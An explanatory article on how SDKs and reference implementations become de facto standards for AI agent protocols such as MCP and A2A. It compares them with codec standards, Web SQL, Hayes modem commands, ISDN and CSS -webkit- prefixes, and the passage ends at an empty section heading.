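# Reference implementations as de facto standards for AI agent protocols

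## Agent protocols and the text and code that define them

An agent protocol is a set of rules for the messages that an AI agent exchanges with software tools or other agents. Two of the best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google began in 2025. Each has a specification, a published text and schema that set out which messages the protocol allows and how each side must behave. Most developers build on a software development kit (SDK), a library that already implements the protocol, and few write their own implementation from the specification. The best-known SDKs usually come from the protocol's makers. A reference implementation is software that its makers offer as a model of how the specification should work. It becomes a de facto standard if so many people use it that everyone else has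 to match it, whether or not a standards body has adopted it.

### Agents, tools and connectors

A language model on its own only produces text. It can explain how to move a meeting, but the user has to change the calendar. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. (The foundation, or AAIF, is the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP.) An agent is a program that takes over this role from the user. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is done.

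The action is usually a tool call. A tool is a function that other software offers, such as searching a database or sending an email. The application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of its inputs. The model replies with structured text that names one tool and fills in the inputs. The application reads this text, has the tool run, and includes the result in what it next sends the model. The company behind the model decides the format of the structured text, while MCP governs how the application communicates with the tool.

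Without a shared protocol, each pairing of an application with a tool needs its own connector. Joining ChatGPT to a company's calendar takes one connector, and joining Claude to the same calendar takes another, so M applications and N tools need about M×N. With a protocol, each application and each tool needs one adapter, and the number falls to M+N. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that is 60 adapters instead of 500 connectors. The idea is older than agents, and MCP's designers took some of it from the Language Server Protocol, which does the same job for code editors and programming languages.

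The arithmetic holds only if any adapter on one side works with any adapter on the other. If a popular application requires something slightly different from the specification, tool developers have to write an exception for it, and each exception brings back some of the M×N integration work.

### One tool call in MCP

MCP has three roles, host, client and server, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates with the code editor Visual Studio Code. The editor is the host, the AI application that a person uses. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can also offer data and ready-made prompts. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. When the editor connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, it creates one client, and when it then connects to a server for files on the local disk, it creates a second. The local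 file server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the host through the operating system, while Sentry's server runs at Sentry and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Lisbon. The client has already sent a `tools/list` request, and the server's reply included a tool named `weather_current`, which requires a location and accepts a choice of units. The model picks that tool. The client then sends the following message, adapted here from the architecture overview:

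```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "travel-app", "version": "1.0" }
    },
    "name": "weather_current",
    "arguments": { "location": "Lisbon", "units": "metric" }
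  }
}
```

The first line identifies the format, JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request, and `method` names the operation. The `_meta` block holds the protocol version, the client's name, and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it can handle. This client can do elicitation: it can put a question to the user if the server needs to know something more. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the version and the capabilities are compulsory on every request and the name is only recommended. A server must reject a request that lacks either compulsory field. If all is well, it replies:

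```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": false,
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Lisbon: 17 °C, light rain" } ]
  }
}
```

If the server had needed more information, `resultType` would have been `input_required`, and the client would have repeated the call with the answers attached and a new `id`. The server reports failures in two ways. For a call to a tool that does not exist, it returns a protocol error. For a call with a bad value, such as a departure date in the past, it returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The client should pass that result to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again.

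Since July 2026, each of these requests has been self-contained. Before then, the client and server opened with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could issue a session ID that the client repeated on every later message. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this design suited one desktop application talking to one local program. It worked badly for companies that ran many copies of a server and spread traffic among them, because each client was stuck with the copy that held its session. In the new "stateless" form, any copy can answer any request. If a server needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument on the next call.

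Developers rarely type any of this. In the Python SDK, the whole request is roughly one line, a call to `call_tool` with the tool's name and arguments. The TypeScript client adds the `_meta` fields automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. This convenience also hides mistakes. The sample request in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes the optional client name in its `_meta` block but omits both required fields. The maintainers probably shortened it for readability, but they did not mark it as shortened, and a server that followed the specification would have to reject it. A developer using an SDK would never find out, because the library fills in the fields.

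### How A2A differs

A2A handles communication between agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. It checks the restaurant's own stock through MCP, where each call has a described input and output. It then reads the supplier's Agent Card, a published description of the supplier's agent that lists its skills, address and security requirements, and gives that agent a job. The job becomes a task with its own identifier, through which the supplier's agent can report progress, ask for more input or propose a substitute. The supplier's agent decides how to do the work and doesn't have to reveal its inner workings. A2A also defines one abstract data model and three official ways to transmit it (JSON-RPC, plain HTTP with JSON, and gRPC, another system for calls between programs), whereas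 MCP defines a single message format.

### Six things that define MCP in practice

A developer who wants to know what MCP requires can look in at least six places. The MCP project itself publishes the first five.

- The prose specification, a set of web pages in English. The Model Context Protocol front page presents it as the authoritative statement of the requirements, "based on the TypeScript schema".
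- That schema, a file of type definitions that fixes the exact shape of every message. The maintainers call it the "source of truth" for messages and structures, and a script generates a second version from it in the more widely used JSON Schema format. A schema can settle that an `id` is a string or a number. It cannot settle whether a server has to limit how often clients call its tools, so for behaviour of that kind there is only the prose.
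- The official SDKs, in ten languages. Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* places five in the top tier (TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust), two in the second and three in the third. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*, a top-tier SDK must have new features ready before the revision that introduces them comes out, so its programmers have to interpret a draft.
- Seven small example servers, for jobs such as reading files or fetching web pages. In the project's own list of its parts, the label "reference implementation" belongs to these and not to the SDKs. Yet in the Model Context Protocol repository that holds them, the maintainers warn that the servers are teaching examples and unfit for production use.
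- A suite of automated conformance tests, available since January 2026, which runs an SDK through set scenarios and checks the messages it exchanges. A top-tier SDK has to pass every applicable test, but tests under dispute do not count until somebody resolves the dispute.
- The companies' own products, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code. Much of MCP is optional, so a feature is of little use to the author of a server until the big hosts support it. Elicitation entered the specification in June 2025. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced it as generally available in Claude in November 2026, seventeen months later.

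The text and code that define a protocol can disagree even within one project. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists fixes for two minor mismatches. A wrong setting in the generator had made the JSON Schema version restrict certain number fields to whole numbers, and one error type had existed in the prose but not in the schema.

Capitalized words in the text show how binding each rule is. RFC 2119, a 1997 memo by internet engineers, defines MUST, SHOULD and MAY. MUST is an absolute requirement, and software that breaks it does not conform. SHOULD is a strong recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY makes a rule optional. Standards writers call binding text normative, as opposed to explanatory. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses all three words: a server MUST validate the inputs to its tools, a client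 SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and the list of tools MAY change over time.

In the specification, "must" and "should" have their formal meanings only when capitalised. The front page uses lower case for the rule that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and the page on tools uses SHOULD for the rule that a human can always refuse a call. An application can therefore still conform if its developers see a good reason to run tools without asking anyone.

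### Revisions and use

MCP's maintainers name each revision of the specification after a date. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky, lists the five revisions so far among the project's milestones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP, with revision 2024-11-05 |
| March 2025 | Revision 2025-03-26 adds remote servers and authorization |
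| June 2025 | Revision 2025-06-18 adds elicitation and structured output |
| November 2025 | Revision 2025-11-25 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic transfers MCP to the new AAIF |
| July 2026 | Revision 2026-07-28 makes the protocol stateless |

According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), its leading members at launch included Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A2A had joined MCP at the foundation by August 2026. The July revision also introduced a promise that maintainers will wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Version 2 of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* supports the newest revision and all earlier ones.

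Use has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of the official SDKs in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025, and more than 5 billion since launch. Their monthly figure covers five of the ten SDKs. An outside tally in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), updated in mid-November 2026, shows about 656 million downloads over 30 days from the main public package registries for JavaScript and Python. The TypeScript SDK accounts for 342 million of those, slightly more than half.

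Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a library, because automated build systems fetch it repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to a measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports 98 times as many calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 as in January, though that ratio depends heavily on how low the January level was. None of these figures gives the share of MCP software that developers wrote without an official SDK, but they do show that a decision in the TypeScript or Python library reaches a great many programs at once.

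So far, text and code have influenced each other. When the July revision removed the handshake, the SDK teams rewrote their libraries to match, and the four SDKs then in the top tier supported the new form on the day of release. For error codes, the specification changed to fit the SDKs. SDK programmers had already chosen codes from a range that JSON-RPC leaves open to implementers. When the maintainers wrote a policy for that range, they kept the existing SDK codes and renumbered the specification's new ones to avoid conflicts, changing one from -32001 to -32020. The people who made these decisions were in charge of both the text and the code. Everyone else who builds on MCP has to choose which to follow when the text and widely used code disagree.

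## Reference implementations, independent implementations and which one has authority

When an MCP library and the MCP specification disagree, a developer needs to know what the library is for. A reference implementation is meant as a model for other implementations, so its behaviour is evidence of what the protocol's makers intended. The behaviour of software written for other purposes is evidence of other things.

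The word "official" in "official SDK" only identifies the publisher. An SDK is meant to save work, so its programmers add things that aren't in the protocol, such as retries and default time limits, and they may skip optional features that few customers want. If an SDK times out requests after 60 seconds, the code alone doesn't show whether the protocol requires that limit or a programmer chose it. The publisher can declare that the SDK is also its reference implementation, but readers will then have the same doubt about every line of the code.

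A sample server shows developers how to use an SDK. It runs on the SDK's code, so it repeats any mistakes in the SDK. A flagship product, such as Claude, shows server authors which features currently reach users, though its maker may have left a feature out for cost or security reasons unrelated to what the specification allows. A test suite gives the expected results for particular inputs but doesn't establish the correct results for inputs it leaves out.

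An independent implementation comes from different people, who work from the specification without reusing another implementation's code. It shows how much of the designers' intent, as expressed in the reference implementation, they managed to write into the specification.

### Four arrangements and a test

| Arrangement | When text and code disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text rules | Programmers fix the code | MCP, by its maintainers' declaration |
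| The code rules by declaration | The code stands, and editors may fix the text | AMR, a speech codec for mobile phones |
| The code rules by use | The text is officially right, but developers match the popular code | Internet Explorer 6, when many web authors tested their pages in nothing else |
| Nothing settles disputes | Each developer picks a reading, and the readings drift apart | Markdown in its first ten years |

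Markdown is a way of formatting web text with plain characters. John Gruber released it in 2004 with an informal description and a script that converted it to HTML. The description left many cases undefined, and the script had bugs that nobody wanted to copy. GitHub, Reddit and others ended up with different dialects.

A protocol's makers say in its documents whether the text or the code has authority. Past cases where the two disagreed show which one has authority in practice, because the maintainers changed the other to match it.

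A single correction to a specification proves little about whether the code has authority, because any text can contain misprints. In 2002 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, corrected a sentence in its speech codec standard G.723.1 in which two index letters had been swapped. That correction doesn't show that the code had authority over the text. The maintainers' reason for an edit matters more than whether the text or the code changed. They may edit a text because it failed to express what they meant, or because the code is wrong but too many programs now depend on it. Only the second reason shows that the code has gained authority through use. MCP has at least one mild example of this, in which the maintainers renumbered error codes in the specification to avoid codes that the SDKs already used.

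### Speech codecs, where the code is part of the standard

A speech codec consists of an encoder, which compresses sound, and a decoder, which rebuilds it. AMR, a codec for mobile phones, works on 20 milliseconds of speech at a time. That is 160 samples of 13 bits each, or 2,080 bits, and the encoder reduces them to between 95 and 244 bits. ETSI's *Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR) speech codec; Transcoding functions* (2017) describes the method in more than 50 pages of prose and formulas. Its opening clause also contains a rule for disputes: if the description and the C code differ, the code "will prevail". (ETSI is the European telecoms standards body, and it publishes this standard for 3GPP, the partnership behind the mobile phone standards.)

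The C code is a numbered standard in its own right. According to ETSI's *ANSI-C code for the Adaptive Multi Rate (AMR) speech codec* (2022), an implementer needs it to build a "bit exact" codec, meaning one whose output matches the reference bit for bit. As a final check, an engineer runs published test sequences through the new codec and compares the files.

The ITU took a similar approach with G.729, a codec common in internet telephony. The first edition (ITU, 1996) refers to the software that "defines this coder", and the decimal numbers in its text are rounded from the values in the C code. The edition now in force, *Coding of speech at 8 kbit/s* (ITU, 2012), includes the C source and the test vectors (inputs with their correct outputs) as "an integral part" of the standard. It also removes a discrepancy between one of the equations and the code.

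Another discrepancy turned up when a programmer wrote a separate G.729 decoder for FFmpeg, an open-source media library. The specification limits one factor, which sharpens the harmonics of a voice, to about 0.8. Software stores this factor as a whole number of 16,384ths, so 0.8 becomes 13107. The ITU's code has 13017, or 0.7945, most likely because someone swapped two digits. Voroshilov (2008) notes in a comment in *g729dec.c* that 13017 does not comply with the specification, but uses it anyway. With 13107, his decoder would have differed from every decoder built on the ITU's code.

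Opus, an audio codec for the internet, has a looser version of the same arrangement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the specification, *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012). Only the decoder is normative, so anyone may write a different encoder as long as the decoder can read its output. This lets companies compete on sound quality. A decoder's output may also differ slightly from the reference decoder's, within a tolerance that a supplied program measures.

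### Why exact output makes this reasonable

Rounding errors in a codec can accumulate. A G.729 or AMR encoder runs much of the decoder's calculation to predict what the decoder will have in memory, then sends corrections to that prediction. If the decoder rounds one number differently, its memory no longer matches the prediction, and it applies the next correction to the wrong starting point. In Opus, the early steps of decoding determine how many bits belong to each later value, so a rounding difference there can make the decoder read the rest of the packet from the wrong place. A tiny difference in the last steps, which only shape the sound, is inaudible.

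A draft of the Opus standard, preserved in the code reviews of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, argues that English is a poor language for specifying thousands of roundings. The arithmetic has to be exact, so a useful specification would need a formal symbolic language, and somebody would then have to resolve conflicts between the formal description and the program. The draft avoids this problem by giving the program priority.

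This works because a codec has one correct output, or a narrow range of them, for each input. Implementers can therefore find the answer to every question in the code, and a machine can check the result. However, the ITU warns that passing the G.729 test vectors is a minimum requirement and does not guarantee correctness on every possible signal.

It also helps that the normative code is fixed. Android keeps a copy of the Opus build instructions, which mention a newer, maintained version of the library but state that the code in the standard remains normative. Changing that code required another standard. *Updates to the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin and Vos, 2017), published five years after the original, patched the C code and left the English text unchanged.

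Two of the patches fixed security faults. With one fault, a very large packet could make the decoder read up to about 60 kilobytes past the end of its data. That fault has a 2013 number in the public vulnerability register, so the normative code contained a known fault for about four years. Surely no competing decoder had to reproduce it. Even where the code is declared normative, engineers need some idea of what it was meant to do, if only to recognise a bug.

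The rule that the code prevails also assumes that there is only one program. The ITU's 2002 corrections covered a case in which the C code for four annexes of G.729 disagreed with the C code for the main standard, and the rule doesn't determine which is correct. The code itself can also need correction. The ITU (2009) fixed several problems in the C code of a related codec, G.729.1, without changing the description.

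Agent protocols lack both features that make normative code work for codecs. Two good weather servers can word their replies differently, offer different tools and respond at different speeds. The specification limits the format of their messages and some of their behavior, and leaves the rest open. The SDKs also change with every release. If the MCP maintainers made one SDK normative, all of its accidental behavior would become mandatory, and the requirements would change with each new version.

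### Why standards bodies ask for independent implementations

If the specification has authority over the implementations, somebody has to check that it is good enough to build from. A single implementation can't show this, because its developers fill gaps in the text from memory, often without noticing, and a client and server built on the same library will agree with each other whatever the specification requires. Two teams writing separate code are more likely to fill a gap differently, and their programs then fail to work together.

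The IETF turned this into a rule. Under RFC 2026, its 1996 description of the standards process, a specification started as a Proposed Standard, usually without requiring working code. To become a Draft Standard, the next level, it needed at least two independent and interoperable implementations from different code bases. This applied to every option and feature, and the editors had to remove any that lacked two. If the technology was patented, the implementers also had to have obtained their licences separately, which showed that a newcomer could get one.

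In 2011, RFC 6410 relaxed the process. It merged the two upper levels into one, Internet Standard, and dropped the formal report on interoperability testing. It still required two independent implementations, and the specification also had to be in wide use. Opus is still a Proposed Standard, so it has never had to meet these requirements.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises many web technologies, has less strict written rules. In 2010, its process document called for an implementation of every feature, and preferably two interoperable ones. Working groups generally treated two as the target. Under the current process, independent interoperable implementations still count as evidence that a specification is ready.

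### Web SQL

Web SQL Database was a proposal to let web pages store data in the browser and search it with SQL, the standard database language. Safari, Chrome and Opera all shipped implementations, but all three used the same database engine, SQLite, to run the SQL.

*Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010) defines much of the feature in detail, including the steps by which a page opens a database and a transaction fails, and the meaning of each of eight error codes. It does not define the SQL itself, which varies between database products. One sentence requires browsers to support the dialect of "Sqlite 3.6.19", and the reference list's entry for SQL reads "The precise dialect has not yet been specified."

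An independent team would have had to find out the rest by experiment. For example, SQLite will by default store the word "hello" in a column declared as integer, which most other databases refuse to do. The team would also have had to match one particular release of SQLite while its developers kept changing the program. In effect, the draft made SQLite's code the authority, and the W3C did not control that project. The working group stopped work on the draft in November 2010 because, according to Hickson's notice, "all interested implementors have used the same SQL backend", while the standards process needed multiple independent implementations.

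Many web developers had wanted the feature. In the comments on Mozilla Hacks' *Beyond HTML5* (2010), one asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to ship it and let developers choose. Arun Ranganathan of Mozilla replied that browser makers would have needed to standardise a subset of SQL first, and that "do what SQLite does" was not a good standard. He also worried that changes between SQLite releases would make web pages unstable.

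The argument continued on a W3C mailing list in 2011. Sicking (2011), also of Mozilla, defended the requirement for two implementations. He wrote that SQLite might be unmaintained in ten years and that some browser makers would not embed it for fear of copyright or patent lawsuits. Aryeh Gregor thought it was unfair to compare SQLite with Internet Explorer 6, because Microsoft owned that browser's code and wrote it for one platform, while SQLite was in the public domain and ran on every major operating system. He agreed that a single implementation stifles innovation in the long run, but thought a second one mattered far less when nobody controlled the first.

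Sicking's worry about maintenance has not come true, since SQLite is still in active development. Gregor was also right that free code removes the worst danger, an owner who changes the terms. The legal objection is harder to answer, because a browser maker that refused to embed SQLite, for whatever reason, had no text to build from and so could not take part. Both points apply to MCP, whose SDKs are open source. Anyone can use them and nobody can withdraw them, but a company that can't use them because of its programming language, hardware or security policy has only the specification to work from.

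According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, Firefox never implemented Web SQL, and Safari dropped it in 2019. Chrome later phased it out too. The specification for the W3C's alternative, IndexedDB, describes behaviour without referring to any database engine. Firefox's developers built their implementation on SQLite, while Chrome's used LevelDB. So the problem with Web SQL was less that browsers shared SQLite than that nobody could implement the specification without it.

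### What MCP's own rules require

MCP's maintainers declare that the specification text is authoritative, and for the shape of messages that text is the TypeScript schema. The schema is written in a programming language but does not run as a client or a server. It gives MCP some of the exactness that Opus's developers wanted from C, without the accidental behavior of a working program. Library programmers then have to turn it into code that checks real messages. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Python and TypeScript SDKs do this with different data-checking libraries, Pydantic and Zod.

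A change to the protocol begins as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* give the procedure:

1. A working group agrees to sponsor the proposal, and the author builds a prototype. Pseudocode is not enough, though the prototype need not be of production quality.
2. The core maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back.
3. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text and the schema changes and completes a reference implementation. Most changes to behaviour also need conformance tests.
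4. The sponsor checks all this and marks the SEP Final.

The reference implementation can be a branch of an official SDK, a modified copy of one or a separate program. No SDK has to release the feature before the SEP becomes Final. "Reference implementation" here means code that proves one feature works. The project also uses the term for its example servers. Neither use includes the released SDKs, which most developers treat as the reference.

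The SEP rule requires less than the IETF's. One implementation shows that a feature can work, but a second one by someone else is needed to show that the text is sufficient. The guidelines require each proposal to be "detailed enough for independent, interoperable implementations", but nobody has to produce two of them. The same person may write the proposal, the prototype and the final text, and is the least likely to notice if the text leaves something out.

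Once a SEP becomes Final, it is kept as a record and no longer changed. If the specification later differs from the SEP or its prototype, the specification takes precedence, but the SEP and prototype can still help explain what a rule was for.

### Do ten SDKs count as ten independent implementations?

MCP's ten official SDKs count as ten independent implementations only if different people wrote them, worked from the specification, and did not copy one another's code.

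Different people wrote many of the SDKs. Anthropic began the TypeScript and Python SDKs, which should probably count as the work of one group. Microsoft helped build the C# SDK, Google the Go SDK, JetBrains the Kotlin SDK and Shopify the Ruby SDK, which makes at least five groups.

It is much less clear that they worked from the specification. In the SEP procedure, the prototype comes before the final text, so when the prototype is a branch of an SDK, that SDK's version of the feature is older than the text it supposedly follows. Teams working on other SDKs can read the branch, and those working on top-tier SDKs have a strong reason to, because they have to finish new features early.

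A programmer can translate a Python implementation into Go function by function, and AI coding tools now make that quick. A translation repeats the original author's misreadings of the specification, so it tests the text no better than a copy would. Implementations in ten languages therefore do not prove that the specification was read independently ten times. Commit histories and design notes would be better evidence of independence.

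The SDK teams also belong to one project and share its chat channels, so they can often ask whoever wrote an unclear sentence in the specification what it means. The answer then goes into the code, and the sentence may stay unclear. This alone shouldn't disqualify the SDKs as independent implementations, because IETF implementers also talk constantly, on mailing lists and at joint test events. But it does make the SDKs weaker evidence that an outsider could implement the protocol from the specification alone.

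Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams each misread one sentence in ten of a specification. If their errors are independent, any two teams will share a misreading of a given sentence at most 1% of the time, and all ten almost never will. Now suppose all ten teams followed a prototype that implements 5% of the sentences incorrectly. All ten SDKs will then be wrong about at least those sentences, and an eleventh built the same way would repeat the errors. Shared errors do occur in practice. Sun and colleagues found that the Python and TypeScript SDKs lack the same two format checks.

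So the ten SDKs are not all independent of one another, but they may well include two independent implementations, which is all the IETF asks for. The Python and C# SDKs, for example, come from different organisations and have separate code, and programs built on them work together. MCP is in a better position than Web SQL, which three products implemented with the same engine. Stronger evidence would come from a team outside the project that built a client and a server from the specification and then connected each to an official SDK. Outside libraries exist, and one of them, mcp-go, is older than the official Go SDK, whose maintainers credit it as an inspiration.

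A2A is similar. Its specification makes a single file the authority on data and messages, so here too the declared authority is a text rather than an implementation. The file is written in Protocol Buffers, Google's language for describing data. Different programmers, from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, have worked on official SDKs for different languages. But developers can generate message-handling code directly from the shared file, and a mistake in it would then reach several SDKs at once. The IETF's 1996 rule would also require two implementations for each of A2A's three ways to transmit messages, so two SDKs that exchange messages only over JSON-RPC would not help meet the requirement for gRPC.

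## How an implementation becomes a de facto standard

An SDK can become the de facto standard for a protocol without anyone declaring it one, as happened on a small scale with MCP's error codes. The process usually has five steps, shown here with an imaginary protocol.

1. Many developers adopt one library early, often because nothing else is ready.
2. The specification is silent or loose on some point. In this case it requires a server to list its tools but doesn't fix their order. The library happens to list them in the order in which the programmer added them.
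3. Users come to depend on what the library does. One popular application passes only the first twenty tools to its model, so server authors learn to add their best tools first.
4. Rivals copy the behaviour. A second library sorts tools alphabetically, which the specification allows, but some of the best tools then fall off the end of the list. Users report a bug, and the library's programmers give in.
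5. The editors write the order into the specification, or they leave the text alone and developers ignore the freedom it gives them.

Software engineers know the third step as Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, who noticed it while replacing old infrastructure at Google. Once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. The effect depends on the number of users. If one user in 10,000 relies on a particular quirk, the chance that at least one user relies on it is about 1% among 100 users and over 99% among 50,000. With 50,000 users, removing the quirk would almost certainly break somebody's program.

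### How errors become permanent

Rival implementations may have to copy plain mistakes too. One cause is the robustness principle, which first appeared in a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol and advises programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that programmers have applied the second half too widely. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, published the document as RFC 9413.

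When a program accepts a slightly wrong message, it keeps working for its users, and the sender's programmers never learn of the mistake. Other senders then make the same mistake without anything breaking. Eventually, a new program that rejects the message can't work with much of the software already in use, so its programmers have to make it accept the message too. Engineers call this "bug-for-bug compatibility".

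Some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a fault of this kind. The specification allows a client to put optional extensions in any order in the message that opens a connection, but these servers dropped the connection if the last extension was empty. Client developers therefore had to know about the fault and put a non-empty extension last.

Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable states for a protocol. If most programs reject faulty messages, developers of a new program discover their mistakes at once and have to fix them. If most programs tolerate the faults, a new program has to tolerate them too. In both states, compatibility with existing software works as an unofficial conformance test, which can override the written one. The first implementations matter most because all later ones have to work with them.

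RFC 9413 recommends that maintainers keep correcting both the specification and faulty programs, and that programs return clear errors when they receive invalid input. For example, MCP requires servers to reject requests that lack a protocol version. But strictness only works if new implementations are likely to encounter it, and a single strict client among many tolerant ones mostly loses users. The remedy also depends on updates, which are easy for an SDK but much harder for a server that somebody set up and forgot. The board's approval of the RFC was broad but not unanimous, and some IETF members doubted that its advice applied in every situation.

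### Network effects in numbers

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Suppose 100 AI applications each accept tool results in one of two forms, A or B. A server developer gains one point for every application the server works with. B is the better design and saves the developer 20 points' worth of work. Supporting both forms lets the server work with all 100 applications but takes 35 points' worth of work.

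| Applications accepting A / B | Value of A | Value of B | Value of both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 70 | 65 | B |
| 60 / 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 | Both |
| 70 / 30 | 70 | 50 | 65 | A |

B is equally good in every row. If an early library has put 70 applications on A, each new developer is better off choosing A, even if they all prefer B. Application makers then have more reason to accept A, and its lead grows. When the split is around 60 to 40, developers take on the extra work of supporting both forms, so both can survive for a while. If B started with no applications, it would have to save more than 100 points to win.

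### Hayes modems

The Hayes Smartmodem of 1981 had no written standard. The computer sent commands and data to the modem over the same wire, and the modem sent the data on over a telephone line. The command `ATDT` followed by a number made it dial. To give a command during a call, the computer first sent `+++` with about a second of silence before and after. If a file contained three plus signs without those pauses, the modem would treat them as data.

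Developers wrote communications software for the Hayes modem's escape sequence because that modem was the most widely used (Slater, 1991, *Hayes Patent History*). Other manufacturers then adopted the sequence so that their modems would work with that software. They had no written specification to follow, so they copied the behavior they could observe, and did so imperfectly. Some modems needed several seconds to recover from a reset. Some required spaces between commands and others didn't. Many communications programs had to detect the model of modem or ask the user to enter special commands for it.

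Hayes also obtained a patent on the pauses in the escape sequence in 1985 and demanded royalties. In a press release, Hayes (1992) announced that an appeals court had upheld the patent and a jury's royalty of 1.75% of modem sales, and that 25 manufacturers had taken licences.

Some makers of cheap modems avoided the fee with a method called the Time Independent Escape Sequence, which dropped the pauses. Their modems switched to command mode whenever `+++AT` followed by a valid command and a carriage return appeared in the data. This rarely happened by accident, but an attacker could cause it with a ping, a test message that a computer answers by sending the contents back. If the ping contained `+++ATH0`, the command to hang up, the victim's computer sent that string back through its modem, and the modem ended the call.

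The ITU published its standard for these commands, *Serial asynchronous automatic dialling and control* (1995), fourteen years after the Smartmodem, and later renumbered it V.250. According to ITU's *Recommendation V.250* (2003), the standard "codifies existing practice" and adds an orderly way to extend it. The American equivalent, TIA's *Data Transmission Systems and Equipment* (2000), likewise records behaviour already common to a large share of manufacturers. By the early 1990s Hayes had fallen behind in faster modems and its competitors had added commands of their own, but the command set that became the standard was still based largely on Hayes's.

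### ISDN telephones

In ISDN, a digital telephone service, no single implementation became the de facto standard. AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch ran a proprietary version of ISDN at Oakbrook, Illinois, starting in 1986, according to *5ESS(R) ISDN Evolution* (1989). The American standard for the subscriber's line followed in 1988. AT&T then planned to support both, because equipment for the proprietary version was already in use.

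Other switch makers had their own versions. *Terminal Portability Study in the RBOC Network* found that the initial versions from AT&T, Northern Telecom and Siemens differed so much that a telephone designed for one maker's switch didn't work with another's. New features on a switch might not work with older telephones either. Subscribers had to use the switch their local telephone company had already bought, so each maker had captive users and little reason to copy the others.

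Lassers (1989), in *ISDN terminal portability in the RBOC networks*, examined two remedies, a programmable telephone and a common interface that Bellcore, the regional telephone companies' joint research organisation, would specify. The telephone companies, which were buying the switches, wanted the common interface. Datapro's *Integrated Services Digital Network (ISDN) Standards* reports an industry-wide agreement to deliver National ISDN 1, based on Bellcore's specifications, by late 1992.

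Later versions, National ISDN 2 and 3, standardised more features, but the old variants persisted. AT&T's *Technical Reference 50010* (1997) still describes limited support for earlier proprietary interfaces on the 5ESS and on Northern Telecom's competing switch, and refers readers to separate manuals for them.

A few large buyers with a shared interest could insist on a common text. MCP has no close equivalent, although server authors can't easily ignore the requirements of the largest hosts.

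### The -webkit- prefixes

Browser makers used to put a prefix on the names of unfinished features in CSS, the language that controls a web page's appearance. The prefix warned developers not to depend on a feature, because it might change or disappear. WebKit, the engine that Apple developed for Safari, used `-webkit-`, so rounded corners were `-webkit-border-radius`.

After 2007, the iPhone and then Android made WebKit the dominant engine on phones. Many developers of mobile sites tested only on those phones and used only the `-webkit-` names for CSS features. Firefox, Opera and Internet Explorer ignored these names, even when they supported the same effect under another name. Pages therefore looked broken in those browsers, and users blamed the browser.

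In February 2012, representatives of Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera told the W3C's CSS working group that they planned to support some `-webkit-` names. Daniel Glazman, the group's co-chairman, publicly appealed to web developers to stop writing for one engine, but it didn't work. Opera began to support some of the names that year, Microsoft followed, and Firefox turned on a set of them by default in 2016. The WHATWG, a standards group that browser makers run, now maintains a specification of the names that browsers have to support.

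One surviving prefixed setting, `-webkit-line-clamp`, cuts a paragraph off after a set number of lines. Developers still commonly write it with two other prefixed settings from an abandoned layout system, and Firefox, which isn't built on WebKit, has accepted the combination since 2019. Browser makers now mostly keep experiments behind a setting that ordinary users leave off, which prevents public sites from depending on them. A warning label had not been enough to stop sites from doing so, and the maintainers of MCP's example servers rely on such a label when they call the servers unfit for production.

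### A reply that the MCP specification does not allow

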